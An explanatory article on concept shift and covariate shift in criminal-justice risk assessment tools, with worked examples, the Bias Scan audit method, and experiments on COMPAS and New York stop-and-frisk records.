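# Concept shift as a source of biased training data: predicting outcomes from another place's or period's records

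## What is concept shift, and how does it differ from covariate shift?

Concept shift occurs when an agency uses a prediction model in a place or period where people with the same recorded characteristics have a different chance of some outcome than they had in the model's training records. The model then gives those people the wrong risk, even if the training records are accurate. Covariate shift is milder and easily confused with concept shift. It occurs when the mix of people differs (more are young, for example, or fewer have a criminal record), but people with the same recorded characteristics have the outcome as often as in the training records.

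Concept shift and covariate shift both matter in criminal justice, where courts, prisons and probation services rely on risk assessment tools. These tools are points scales or statistical models that estimate a person's chance of rearrest, reconviction or missing court. Agencies often adopt a tool from another jurisdiction, or keep using one many years after it was built.

### What a risk tool learns

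The builder of a prediction tool starts with records of people whose outcomes are already known. Each record contains predictors (X), such as age and number of prior arrests, and an outcome (Y), such as rearrest within two years. The fitting procedure calculates how often the outcome followed each combination of predictors and turns those frequencies into scores. A new defendant's score is based on how often the outcome occurred among similar people in the records.

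Some models use very few predictors. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) examines one that uses only age and past arrests. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) uses a large dataset, a random sample of 300,000 people at arraignment (the hearing where a court reads out the charges) in one urban jurisdiction in the United States. The outcome is an arrest for a violent crime after release.

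Interpreting a score requires knowing the exact outcome it predicts. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out that changing the time horizon in the definition of recidivism changes the base rate, the overall share of people who have the outcome. The simple model in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* is trained on future arrests as a stand-in for future crime, but the two can differ. This flaw in the choice of Y can do damage even if the tool is used only in the setting where it was developed. Concept shift is a separate problem that arises when the setting changes.

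### The assumption of one joint distribution

The training setting is the place and period the records come from, and the target setting is the place and period where the predictions are used. In each setting, the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the share of all people who have each combination of predictors X and outcome Y, such as the percentage with prior arrests and a rearrest, or with prior arrests and no rearrest. Standard methods for predicting new people's outcomes from old records assume that this distribution is the same in both settings. Amos Storkey writes in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, that textbook methods presume either that the two settings match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

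The usual way of testing a model does little to detect concept shift. In the arraignment study, the researchers divided their 300,000 cases at random, fitted the model on one half and tested it on the other. Both halves come from the same jurisdiction, so the test is a reasonable guide to how the model would do on more cases of the same kind. It doesn't measure how the model would do in the next county, or in the same county ten years later. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers evaluate most models intended to be fair under the same assumption, that all the data come from a single population, and describes this assumption as strong.

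To see what can go wrong, it helps to split the joint distribution into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of people. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the chance of the outcome for people with particular predictors, and it is the part a risk tool tries to learn. Each factor can differ between the settings while the other stays put, and this gives the two definitions:

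- **Covariate shift:** P(X) differs between the training and target settings, and P(Y|X) is the same.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) differs between the training and target settings.

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for a predictor. In a related kind of shift, called label shift or prior probability shift, the overall rate of the outcome, P(Y), differs, but the mix of predictors among people with the outcome and among those without it, P(X|Y), stays the same.

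### Three counties

Suppose a tool uses only whether a person has any prior arrests to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. Its builders used records from county A, where half the people have priors. Of those without priors, 20% reoffend, and of those with priors, 50% do, so the tool gives scores of 20% and 50%. The overall rate is 35%.

County B adopts the tool. Only 20% of people there have priors, but the reoffending rates for people with and without priors are the same as in A, so the difference between the counties is a covariate shift. The overall rate in B is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%, a large drop of nine points from A. The tool's scores are still accurate, since someone with priors in B has a 50% chance of reoffending, as scored. An official who compared only the overall rates might wrongly conclude that the tool exaggerates.

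County C is an example of concept shift. It has the same mix of people as A, half with priors and half without, but only 10% of those without priors and 30% of those with priors reoffend there. The tool still gives scores of 20% and 50%, which are too high for both groups.

| | County A (training) | County B | County C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with priors | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Reoffending rate without priors | 20% | 20% | 10% |
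| Reoffending rate with priors | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Overall reoffending rate | 35% | 26% | 20% |
| Average score from the tool | 35% | 26% | 35% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 38% | 14% | 44% |

Three common measures of a tool's performance react to these changes in rather different ways.

A tool is calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed rates, so about 30% of the people scored at 30% should have the outcome. The tool in the example is perfectly calibrated in A and B. It is badly calibrated in C, where 10% of the people scored at 20% reoffend and 30% of the people scored at 50% do. Calibration is the only one of the three measures that clearly distinguishes the two kinds of shift in the example.

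The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Of 1,000 people in county A, 350 reoffend, 250 of them with priors, and 650 do not, 400 of them without priors. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives 350 × 650 = 227,500 pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in 250 × 400 = 100,000 of them, and the two tie in 102,500. Counting ties as half gives 151,250 out of 227,500, or 0.66.

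The same sum gives an AUC of 0.62 for county B, where every score is right, and 0.66 for county C, where every score is wrong. The AUC falls in B because most people there now belong to one group with one score, which produces more ties and leaves the tool less to sort. It hardly changes in C because it depends only on the order of the scores, and people with priors are still the riskier group. An agency that monitored only the AUC would therefore worry about B instead of C.

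The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags as high risk, so it depends on the cut-off for flagging. If the cut-off is a score of 40% or more, the tool flags everyone with priors in this example. In county A, 250 of the 650 people who do not reoffend have priors, so the false positive rate is 38%. In county C, the rate is 44% (350 of 800), and everyone the tool flags there has a true risk well below 40%.

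Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, give a general formula that shows why concept shift changes the false positive rate. Write r for a person's true risk, P(Y|X). The false positive rate is the sum of 1 − r over flagged people divided by the sum of 1 − r over everybody. For county C, using population shares, that is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80, again 44%. The share of people flagged depends only on the predictors, so it is 50% in both A and C. If error rates change by different amounts in different groups, a tool with equal error rates across groups where it was trained can have unequal ones elsewhere.

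A change in the false positive rate does not prove concept shift, though. In county B, the rate falls to 14% only because fewer people have priors.

The shift in county C is also hard to notice. *Considering the Environment*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, gives an extreme example in which the pictures a classifier receives stay the same, but everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa. Nobody could detect this from the pictures alone. County C is a less drastic example. The people who come before its courts have the same mix of records as those in county A, and the difference shows only when their outcomes come in, up to two years later.

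### Why the recorded predictors matter

The good result in county B requires that the tool learned the right rate for each kind of person and that the two counties share those rates.

Storkey argues that covariate shift by itself calls for no change to a model. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, and a public smoking ban changes how much other people smoke. Leaving passive smoking aside, the risk of a person whose habits stay the same does not change, so the prediction shouldn't either. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira had argued in 2000 that it can help to give more weight to training records that resemble the target population. Storkey accepts that weighting helps when the model is too simple to express the true P(Y|X). He argues that the gains come from using a simple model locally, where the new people are, and that a model that already had P(Y|X) right would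 not need them.

If the builders in county A had left out prior arrests and given everyone the same score of 35%, the tool would be calibrated there, though useless for telling people apart. In county B, the score would be nine percentage points too high on average.

That failure can also be described as concept shift. In the crude tool's data, everyone has the same recorded predictors, and people with those predictors reoffend at 35% in A and at 26% in B. If the file also included prior arrests, the same two counties would show covariate shift. The kind of shift a tool meets therefore depends partly on the world and partly on what the file records. Missing variables of this sort are one reason why *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in P(Y|X) as prevalent in tabular data. Criminal records are tabular and contain fairly few variables.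 In image recognition, changes in P(X) are more common, since people label the same picture in much the same way everywhere.

Storkey warns that a model can predict very well in a stable setting without reflecting what causes the outcome. If something in that setting changes, P(Y|X) may change too, and good past performance is no evidence that it won't. This concern applies to prior arrests, which come before a rearrest but don't necessarily cause it.

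### Where the terms came from

The idea of a shifting "concept" comes from research on programs that learn a category, called the "target concept", from examples arriving one at a time. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, developed programs that rely only on a window of recent examples and store old descriptions in case earlier conditions return. They started from the premise that a concept may depend on a context hidden from the learner. For example, what counts as mild weather differs between Siberia and Central Africa. In a more technical case, a program had to recognise overloaded computers from the lengths of their queues, but what counted as overloaded depended on the kind of work the machines were doing, which the program had no record of. Widmer and Kubat cite a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger as an example of earlier use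 of the phrase "concept drift".

The term "covariate shift" can be dated more exactly. In the closing chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls that he thought of it for the title of his 2000 paper. Someone at a workshop in Tokyo later asked why it was called that, and Shimodaira concluded that "my attempt for indicating the context was a failure".

By 2012, researchers were using these terms inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the competing definitions. It noted that a paper by Cieslak and Chawla used "covariate shift" for a change in P(Y|X), although the term usually means that P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The 2012 paper proposed "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution between training and test data, and "concept shift" in place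 of "concept drift". Many writers still say "drift", especially for change over time.

The proposal did not settle what "concept shift" covers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use it for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, as do Mishler and Dalmasso. When the outcome causes the predictors, as a disease causes symptoms, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use it for a change in P(X|Y) instead. Barrainkua and colleagues note that the term first meant a change in P(Y|X) and that later authors extended it to other conditional distributions. The textbook chapter uses it only when the definition of the label itself changes, such as the criteria for a mental illness. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines it as any difference in P(Y|X), with no condition on P(X).

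The choice of definition matters for a county with B's mix of people and C's rates, where 14% reoffend overall. Under the strict definition, it has neither covariate shift nor concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such double changes aside as rarer than the others and, at the time, "impossible to solve". Barrainkua and colleagues think that most shifts in real settings are compound, with several parts of the distribution changing together. This seems the safer assumption for tools used across counties or decades, so the definition with no condition on P(X) suits those tools better. A defendant with priors in that county has a 30% risk but a score of 50%, and the score would be just as wrong if the mix of people had stayed the same. This gap can exist even when the old records are a perfectly accurate sample of the county they came from, so it differs, at least in origin, from differential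 sampling bias, which is a flaw in the sampling of the training data. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) quantifies how far that flaw carries over into a model's predictions.

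## How can accurate records from elsewhere be a biased sample?

Ravishankar and colleagues define differential sampling bias by its result. It occurs when a subgroup in the training data has the outcome more or less often, given its predictors, than the same subgroup does in the population of interest. Skewed selection can cause this, as in their example of marijuana possession in the United States, for which police arrested Black people at much higher rates although use was similar across the population. Concept shift can also cause it, even when no one has drawn the sample badly. If a court in county C wants to predict what its own defendants will do, county A's files contain too many reoffenders, even if A's clerks kept them carefully.

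Whether records are a biased sample depends on which population they are supposed to represent. These records represent county A accurately, but an agency in C that trains a tool on them is treating them as a sample of C, and they are a biased sample of C. Similarly, a file can be correct about the defendants of twenty years ago and still contain too many rearrests, for each type of person, to represent defendants today.

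The word "sampling" is a little misleading here because it suggests that the agency could fix the bias by collecting more records from county A or drawing them more carefully. Doing so would only give a more precise estimate of county A's rates, when the agency needs the rates for a different county.

### The bias factor

Ravishankar and colleagues measure the bias in odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 30% risk means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A subgroup has differential sampling bias with factor Δ if the training data multiply the true odds by Δ for everyone in it. With p for the true risk in the target setting, the risk in the training data is

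Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

The formula comes from a weighted draw. Suppose 1,000 people in the target setting share the same predictors, and 300 of them will reoffend. In the training sample, each reoffender is twice as likely to appear as each non-reoffender. The 300 reoffenders then count as 600 and the other 700 people count as 700, so reoffenders make up 600 / 1,300 of the sample. With p = 0.30 and Δ = 2, the training risk is 0.46.

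A Δ of 2 doubles the odds, but it raises a 5% risk only to 9.5% and a 90% risk only to 95%. The error in percentage points is largest for risks in the middle of the scale, where a score is most likely to change a decision. The AUC within the subgroup stays the same.

The definition covers only factors above 1, where the training data contain too many people with the outcome. If the data contain too few, an analyst can apply the same definition by swapping the two outcomes and predicting "no rearrest" instead.

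The shift between counties A and C from the earlier example looks like this when county C is the target:

| | True risk in C | Odds in C | Risk in A's records | Odds in A's records | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior arrests | 10% | 0.11 | 20% | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Prior arrests | 30% | 0.43 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.33 |

Any concept shift can be written in this way, with one factor for each combination of predictors, provided no risk is exactly 0% or 100%. But the definition requires a single Δ for the whole subgroup, and even this simple invented example doesn't quite have one. Using a factor of 2.25 for everybody would cause only a small error here, putting people with priors at 49% in the training data instead of 50%. A real shift may be less even. If rearrests had fallen only among people under 25, for example, the earlier records would have a factor well above 1 for that group and a factor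 of 1 for everyone else.

### Drawing too many people from a group

A training file can contain far too many or too few people from a subgroup without having this bias. Ravishankar and colleagues note that there is no differential sampling bias if P(Y|X) for the subgroup stays the same. In county B, for example, Δ is 1 for people with priors and for people without them.

Other writers use "sampling bias" for problems with the number of records. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) distinguish two such problems in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*. Sample size bias arises when the training data have the right proportions but too few records. Underrepresentation bias arises when some groups make up a disproportionately small share of the data. Both can harm a group because a model estimates rates poorly from few cases. In principle, more records of the same kind would remove this estimation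 error, but no number of records from the training setting would remove a Δ.

Zhioua and colleagues found that extra records often failed to improve fairness either. They trained five kinds of classifier on three benchmark datasets and added records from the underrepresented group. This typically increased the measured discrimination, since the new records came from the same biased distribution as the old ones. Balancing the data by outcome worked better. However, selecting records by outcome introduces another bias, because it changes how often the outcome occurs among people with the same predictors. Risk scores built from those records will be wrong until someone corrects for this.

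It can also be hard to guess the direction of the bias from how the records were made. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) studied selective labels, which are outcomes known only for some people. Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search that person, and they decide whom to search partly on behaviour they don't record. Suppose that half of the pedestrians with identical recorded facts act nervously, and that 30% of the nervous ones and 10% of the others carry contraband. The true rate is 20%. Officers who search only when they put the chance above 25% will search the nervous half, so the rate in their records will be 30%, a Δ of about 1.7. If the same officers are so prejudiced that they search every Black pedestrian, the recorded rate for Black pedestrians will be the true 20%, a Δ of 1. A model trained on these searches would overstate the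 risk for white pedestrians and estimate it correctly for Black pedestrians.

Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". The reversal disappears if the model learns to predict the officer's decision to search, or if the analyst assumes that everyone the police didn't search was carrying nothing. Ravishankar and colleagues object that the analysis makes a strong assumption about the selection process and does not cover how an auditor might detect the resulting bias. Their own Δ doesn't require an account of how the records became skewed, so it can cover concept shift, where there may be no selection at all.

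### How the bias reaches the scores

A model that fits its training data well will reproduce their bias in full. Ravishankar and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

- The model is flexible enough to learn the true rates in its training data, given enough records.
- Every combination of predictors that occurs in the target setting also occurs in the training data.
- No combination has a risk of exactly 0% or 100%.

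As the number of training records grows, the predicted risk for each person in the subgroup converges to Δp / (Δp + 1 − p). With p = 0.30 and Δ = 2, this limit is 46%, and more training data only bring the prediction closer to it.

An auditor who has outcomes from the target setting can look for the gap between 46% and 30%. But it is hard to know where to look, because the affected people may be a group that nobody thought of checking, such as women under 25 with a misdemeanour charge. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presents Bias Scan, a method that searches for the subgroup whose outcomes depart most clearly from the model's predictions.

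Of the enormous number of possible subgroups, Bias Scan considers only those that an auditor can describe by listing the permitted values of each predictor. These include "women of any race with no priors" but not "Black men and white women", because permitting both sexes and both races would also include Black women and white men. Even with this restriction, four predictors with five values each give 31⁴ subgroups, more than 900,000.

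Instead of checking them all, the algorithm climbs towards a high score in steps, which Ravishankar and colleagues set out in their appendix:

1. It starts from a random subgroup.
2. It picks one predictor at random and finds the set of values for that predictor that gives the highest score, leaving the other predictors alone.
3. It moves on to another predictor and repeats this until no change to any of them raises the score.
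4. It starts again from a new random subgroup, many times over, and keeps the best result.

The restarts are necessary because a single climb can end at a subgroup that scores higher than its neighbours but isn't the best overall. The second step is fast because a mathematical property of the score makes the work grow in proportion to the number of values a predictor has, not the number of possible sets of values.

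The score itself compares two hypotheses about a subgroup S. Under one, the model's predicted odds are right for everybody. Under the other, the true odds in S are q times the predicted odds. To find people whose risk is too high, the scan considers values of q between 0 and 1 and chooses the one that fits the outcomes best. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the second hypothesis:

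F(S) = max over q of [ Σ yᵢ ln q − Σ ln(1 − p̃ᵢ + q p̃ᵢ) ]

Here p̃ᵢ is the model's prediction for person i, yᵢ is 1 if that person had the outcome and 0 if not, and the sums run over everyone in S.

In the running example, the training data doubled the odds, so the best q should be about one half. Each person in the subgroup who does not reoffend then adds 0.262 to the score, and each person who does subtracts 0.431. If the predicted 46% were correct, the subtractions would outweigh the additions on average. At the true rate of 30%, the score rises by an average of 0.7 × 0.262 − 0.3 × 0.431, or about 0.054 per person, so the evidence builds as records are added.

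Zhang and Neill tried the method on the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in many American jurisdictions, with data on 6,172 defendants. They converted its ten risk groups into predicted reoffending rates and scanned for errors. Defendants with more than five prior offences reoffended more often than predicted (72% against 60%), and those with none reoffended less often (29% against 38%). After adjusting for this, they found that young men still reoffended more often than predicted. Women charged with misdemeanours in five of the ten risk groups reoffended less often (21% against 38%), which means the predicted odds were about 2.3 times the observed odds. They found no significant racial bias.

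The result for women deserves some caution because it covers only 202 people and the five risk groups (2, 3, 6, 9 and 10) follow no obvious pattern. But Zhang and Neill did account for the breadth of the search by simulating outcomes from the model's own predictions, to see what scores occur when those predictions are correct. They obtained a p-value of 0.035.

A high score also doesn't show what caused the error. Zhang and Neill were mainly interested in models too simple to fit every subgroup, and such models can make errors even when the setting hasn't changed. An agency that runs the scan on a borrowed tool and finds a badly predicted group knows that the tool's scores are wrong for that group, but not yet whether the other county's records caused the errors.

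Whether a scan beats simpler checks depends on how the bias is spread. In simulations with 100 affected records, Zhang and Neill compared the scan with a lasso regression, which looks for patterns in a model's errors and discards weak ones. The lasso did better when the bias was concentrated in one combination of two or three predictors. When the bias was spread over several related combinations, the scan detected about 60% of cases and the lasso roughly 25%. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) reports a related pattern for a later method, Conditional Bias Scan. Two other audit methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, almost matched it when the bias affected nearly everyone in a protected class, but did poorly when the bias affected a small part of the class.

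All these methods audit a model's predictions. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes a distance measure, independent of any particular classifier, for judging the quality of the data themselves.

### How much bias an audit can detect

A search through thousands of subgroups will always find one that did better than predicted, if only by luck. An auditor therefore needs to know how high the score can get when the model is right.

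Ravishankar and colleagues derive a limit by giving luck a freer hand than it has in practice. They let the search combine any profiles it likes, where a profile is one complete combination of predictor values. The highest-scoring collection then consists of exactly those profiles that add to the score. Each profile's contribution, counted as zero if the search leaves it out, has a mean of at most 0.202 and a standard deviation of at most 0.523. If the test data contain M profiles, and M is more than about 30, the total approximately follows a normal distribution. This gives the threshold

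h(α) = 0.202M + 0.523 Φ⁻¹(1 − α) √M

where α is the chance of a false alarm that the auditor will accept. Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. With 100 profiles, the threshold is 20.2 + 8.6, or about 28.8.

The real search covers only subgroups that the auditor can describe predictor by predictor, so chance can raise the score less than the formula allows. False alarms should therefore be rarer than α, but the search will also miss some real biases. However, the proof assumes so much training data that an unbiased model's predictions are exactly right. A model trained on a dataset of ordinary size makes small errors even without any shift, and these also raise the score, which makes false alarms more likely.

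The amount of test data an audit needs depends on the threshold and the score per record. At p = 0.30 and Δ = 2, each record from the subgroup adds about 0.054 to the score, which reaches 28.8 after about 530 records. The next table repeats the calculation for other factors, with the true risk still at 30% and M at 100.

| Δ | Predicted risk | Average score per record | Subgroup records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
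| 1.25 | 35% | 0.005 | about 5,400 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 0.018 | about 1,600 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.054 | about 530 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.140 | about 210 |

At these figures, the expected score just equals the threshold. With 530 records and Δ = 2, an unlucky run of outcomes could hide the bias almost half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 95% requires roughly 800 records.

Ravishankar and colleagues also compute the minimum detectable bias, which is the smallest Δ whose score clears the threshold for a fixed set of test records. They prove that, with enough training and test data, the scan will detect any Δ above 1. But a county with a few hundred women in its test data could overpredict their risk by nine percentage points (the 39% row of the table), and the audit would probably not detect it.

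The threshold rises with the number of profiles but doesn't depend on the number of test records. An agency that records more facts about each person, or divides age into finer bands, has more profiles and therefore a higher threshold. With 1,000 profiles, the threshold is about 229, and detecting the same doubling of the odds takes some 4,200 subgroup records instead of 530.

All of these must be records from the target setting, not held-back training cases, and they must include outcomes, which are often scarce.

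### The COMPAS experiment

Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether the theory holds for a real dataset of limited size, using records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the records for a 2016 investigation that argued the COMPAS tool was biased against Black defendants. The researchers trained their own models, without the COMPAS scores, to predict rearrest within two years from five predictors: gender, race, the degree of the charge, whether the person was under 25, and the number of prior offences in three bands.

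In each trial, they put a random 80% of the defendants in the training data and the rest in the test data. They then redrew the training records of one subgroup, either all women or only white women, giving people who had been rearrested a weight of Δ and the others a weight of 1. They left everything else unchanged. They tried both logistic regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each predictor, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. They raised Δ from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25 and averaged over 100 trials for each combination of settings.

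Two measurements show how well the audit worked. One is the Bias Scan score, which the theory predicts. The other is the overlap between the subgroup the scan found and the one the researchers had altered, calculated as the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 1 means the scan found exactly the altered subgroup.

When the bias affected all women, the logistic regression matched the theory almost perfectly, and the overlap was about 1 once Δ exceeded the minimum detectable level. The random forest gave similar results, with scores slightly above the theoretical prediction at high Δ. Ravishankar and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since after such heavy reweighting some profiles may have had few or no people left without a rearrest. For white women, a smaller group, the random forest's scores departed further from the theory, and the overlap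 was about 0.9.

The logistic regression failed when the bias affected only white women. The scan's scores stayed far below the theoretical ones, and the overlap levelled off at around 0.4, even for very large Δ. The model had one term for being a woman and one for being white, but no interaction term to let its prediction for white women differ from what those two terms imply together. It could only raise the predicted risk somewhat for all women and for all white people.

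An invented example with four equal-sized groups illustrates the effect on the scores. Everyone's true risk is 30%, but in the training data white women, and only they, have twice their true odds.

| | True risk | Risk in the training data | Logistic model without the interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 30% | 46% | 42% |
| Other women | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| White men | 30% | 30% | 34% |
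| Other men | 30% | 30% | 26% |

The white women's scores are less wrong than their records alone would make them, but the distortion in those records now also affects the scores of other women and white men, and the remaining men get scores that are too low. An auditor looking at these predictions would have trouble telling which part of the data had the problem.

When Ravishankar and colleagues added an interaction term for white women, the scores again matched the theory almost perfectly. They could fix the model easily because they knew which term was missing. An agency using a borrowed tool usually wouldn't know that, and the points scales common in criminal justice are additive, much like the failed model.

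The experiment is good evidence that a known bias in the data carries over into the predictions as expected from the theory. It is weaker evidence about concept shift, because the shift was simulated. All the defendants came from one county in the same two years, and the researchers multiplied the odds by the same factor for everyone in the chosen subgroup. In real records from another jurisdiction, the odds would probably differ by different amounts for different people, and the mix of people would probably differ too.

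The file also contains too many people who were rearrested, a real case of one outcome being drawn too often. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had rightly dropped people without a rearrest if their COMPAS screening came after 1 April 2014, too late for two years of follow-up, but had kept people screened in the same months who had already been rearrested. As a result, the file contains 3,251 people with a rearrest within two years instead of 2,253, and the rearrest rate is 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The number of people without a rearrest is 3,963 either way, so the mistake amounts to a Δ of 3,251 / 2,253, or 1.44, across the whole file. Barenstein's figures imply a factor of roughly 1.4 for Black defendants and 1.5 for white defendants.

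The experiment is still valid, because the random split put the surplus in both the training and test data, and the researchers measured only the extra bias they added to the training data. But an audit could miss the surplus if someone trained a model on this file and scanned it against held-back cases from the same file. They would find nothing wrong, even though the predicted risks would be nearly nine percentage points too high on average.

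### The stop-and-frisk experiment

Ravishankar and colleagues also studied a bias they had not created themselves, using records of the New York Police Department's practice of stopping and sometimes frisking pedestrians. The records covered 760,489 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. In 2013, a federal court ruled that the department's tactics unconstitutionally targeted New Yorkers of colour.

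The design builds on *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016), which estimated the chance of finding a weapon from what officers could have known before each stop. In 43% of the stops for suspected weapon possession in 2011 and 2012, that chance was 1% or less, and Black and Hispanic people made up a disproportionate share of those stopped at such low odds. Making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance would have recovered half the weapons.

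Ravishankar and colleagues fitted a similar model, which estimated the chance of finding a weapon from the stop's location and 18 recorded circumstances, such as a suspicious bulge or a witness report. If officers had made only the high-probability stops, those with an estimated chance of at least 10%, they would have made 4.8% as many stops and still found 46% of the weapons. The share of people stopped who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have risen from 9% to 23%.

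This imagined policy was the target setting, and the department's real practice was the training setting. The model used borough, sex and age to predict whether the person stopped was Black. No agency would want such a model, but it can be used to measure how far the low-probability stops skewed the data. The test data contained only high-probability stops. The researchers added 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the low-probability stops to the training data, and each time trained a random forest and ran Bias Scan.

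With all the low-probability stops included, the scan picked out people of both sexes under 70 in every borough except the Bronx. In this group, the real practice multiplied the odds that a person stopped was Black by 2.675. For example, if half the people stopped in some part of the group were Black under the alternative policy, about 73% would be Black under the real practice. The scan returned the same group at every level above zero, and its scores were consistently about 16% lower than the theory predicted.

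The agreement shows that the scan consistently finds the same group, but it is weaker evidence that this group is the right one, because the researchers did not know the true subgroup or the true Δ. They treated the group that the scan had found at 100% as the true one, and calculated Δ from the share of Black people within it. Ravishankar and colleagues also call the high-probability stops "less biased" rather than unbiased, since these stops still reflect where officers chose to patrol.

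They attribute the 16% gap to their use of one constant Δ for a bias that varied from person to person. How much this matters depends on how an agency plans to use the result. An average factor is enough to show that a tool overstates a group's risk. But if the agency corrected the scores by dividing everyone's predicted odds by that factor, people whose own factor was lower would get scores that are too low. For a shift as even as the one between counties A and C, the remaining error would be a fraction of a percentage point. If the records overstated the odds fourfold for half the group and were right for the other half, a single correction would leave both halves with the wrong risk.

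## Why does the link between a person's record and reoffending change?

The link between a person's record and a later arrest depends on what people do, how police and courts respond, and how the result is recorded. A change in any of these can cause concept shift, and several often change together.

### Changed behaviour

Young Americans came to report committing fewer crimes. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which uses large, nationally representative samples, the share of men aged 14 to 19 who reported a property crime fell from 41% in the cohort that began in 1979 to 17% in the one that began in 1997. For a tool that used only age and sex to predict such crimes, the 1979 cohort's answers would have a Δ of about 3.4 as a sample of the 1997 cohort.

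Arrest figures from California suggest a similar change in a later generation. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) adjusted violent felony arrest rates for age and for conditions that affected everyone in a given year. *Are Younger Generations Committing Less Crime* reports that the adjusted rates stayed fairly constant for people born between 1960 and the early 1990s, then dropped notably for those born later. PPIC did not try to identify the reasons, but teenagers were also drinking and using drugs less. Researchers studying birth cohorts in Chicago suggested that smartphones and video games may have kept young people out of risky situations (Harvard Gazette, 2021).

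The California figures count arrests, however, so they could also have fallen because police made fewer arrests for the same conduct.

### Changed policing and charging

*The Great Decoupling* (Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler, 2019) compares people's reported offences with their arrests in two cohorts of the same national survey. The 1979 cohort had 5,837 people and the 1997 cohort had 8,683, all aged 18 to 23. According to Social Work Today, 18% of those arrested in the older cohort and 70% in the younger one said they had committed no offence. Drugs may account for some of the 70%, because the study counted only offences more serious than illegal drug use, as Pacific Standard explains in *Millennials Are More Likely to Face Arrest Than Gen X’ers*.

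A change like this affects both the predictors and the outcome. Suppose that in any two-year period, 200 of a town's 1,000 residents each have a 60% chance of offending and the other 800 have a 10% chance. Police arrest half of the people who offend. Under light policing they also arrest 5% of the people who don't, and under heavy policing 25%. After one period, some residents have a prior arrest, and the next period shows what those residents do:

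| | Light policing | Heavy policing |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a prior arrest | 140 | 300 |
| Share of them who offend again | 33% | 23% |
| Share of them whom police arrest again | 20% | 31% |

Each person behaves the same in both columns. A prior arrest is weaker evidence of offending under heavy policing because so many people who haven't offended have one. But police also rearrest more of the people with priors. A tool trained on rearrests under light policing would give this group a score of 20%, which is too low under heavy policing, where police rearrest 31% of them even though the group offends less.

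The same record can also mean different things for different people in one city. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She wrote that she could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", but that three arrests suggested a white man was a serious offender.

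Differences in charging also affect the link. According to Bao and colleagues, some tools use the charges entered at booking, which depend on the officer's discretion and nobody has yet vetted. Changes in the law matter too, because a tool's builder must decide whether to count old convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime.

### Offending or recording?

Rearrest is only a stand-in for reoffending. If we leave aside arrests of people who haven't offended, the rearrest rate is a product of two rates:

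P(rearrest | X) = P(reoffence | X) × P(arrest | reoffence, X)

Suppose the rearrest rate for people with priors falls from 30% to 20%. Their reoffending rate may have fallen from 60% to 40% while police kept catching half of the reoffenders. Or the reoffending rate may have stayed at 60% while the share of reoffenders police catch fell from half to a third. Both explanations produce the same arrest rates, so more arrest records would not show which is right. A court would still want to know, because the public is safer only if reoffending has fallen.

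National arrest trends probably reflect changes in both crime and enforcement. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* links the arrest patterns of the last four decades to falling crime and shifts in enforcement.

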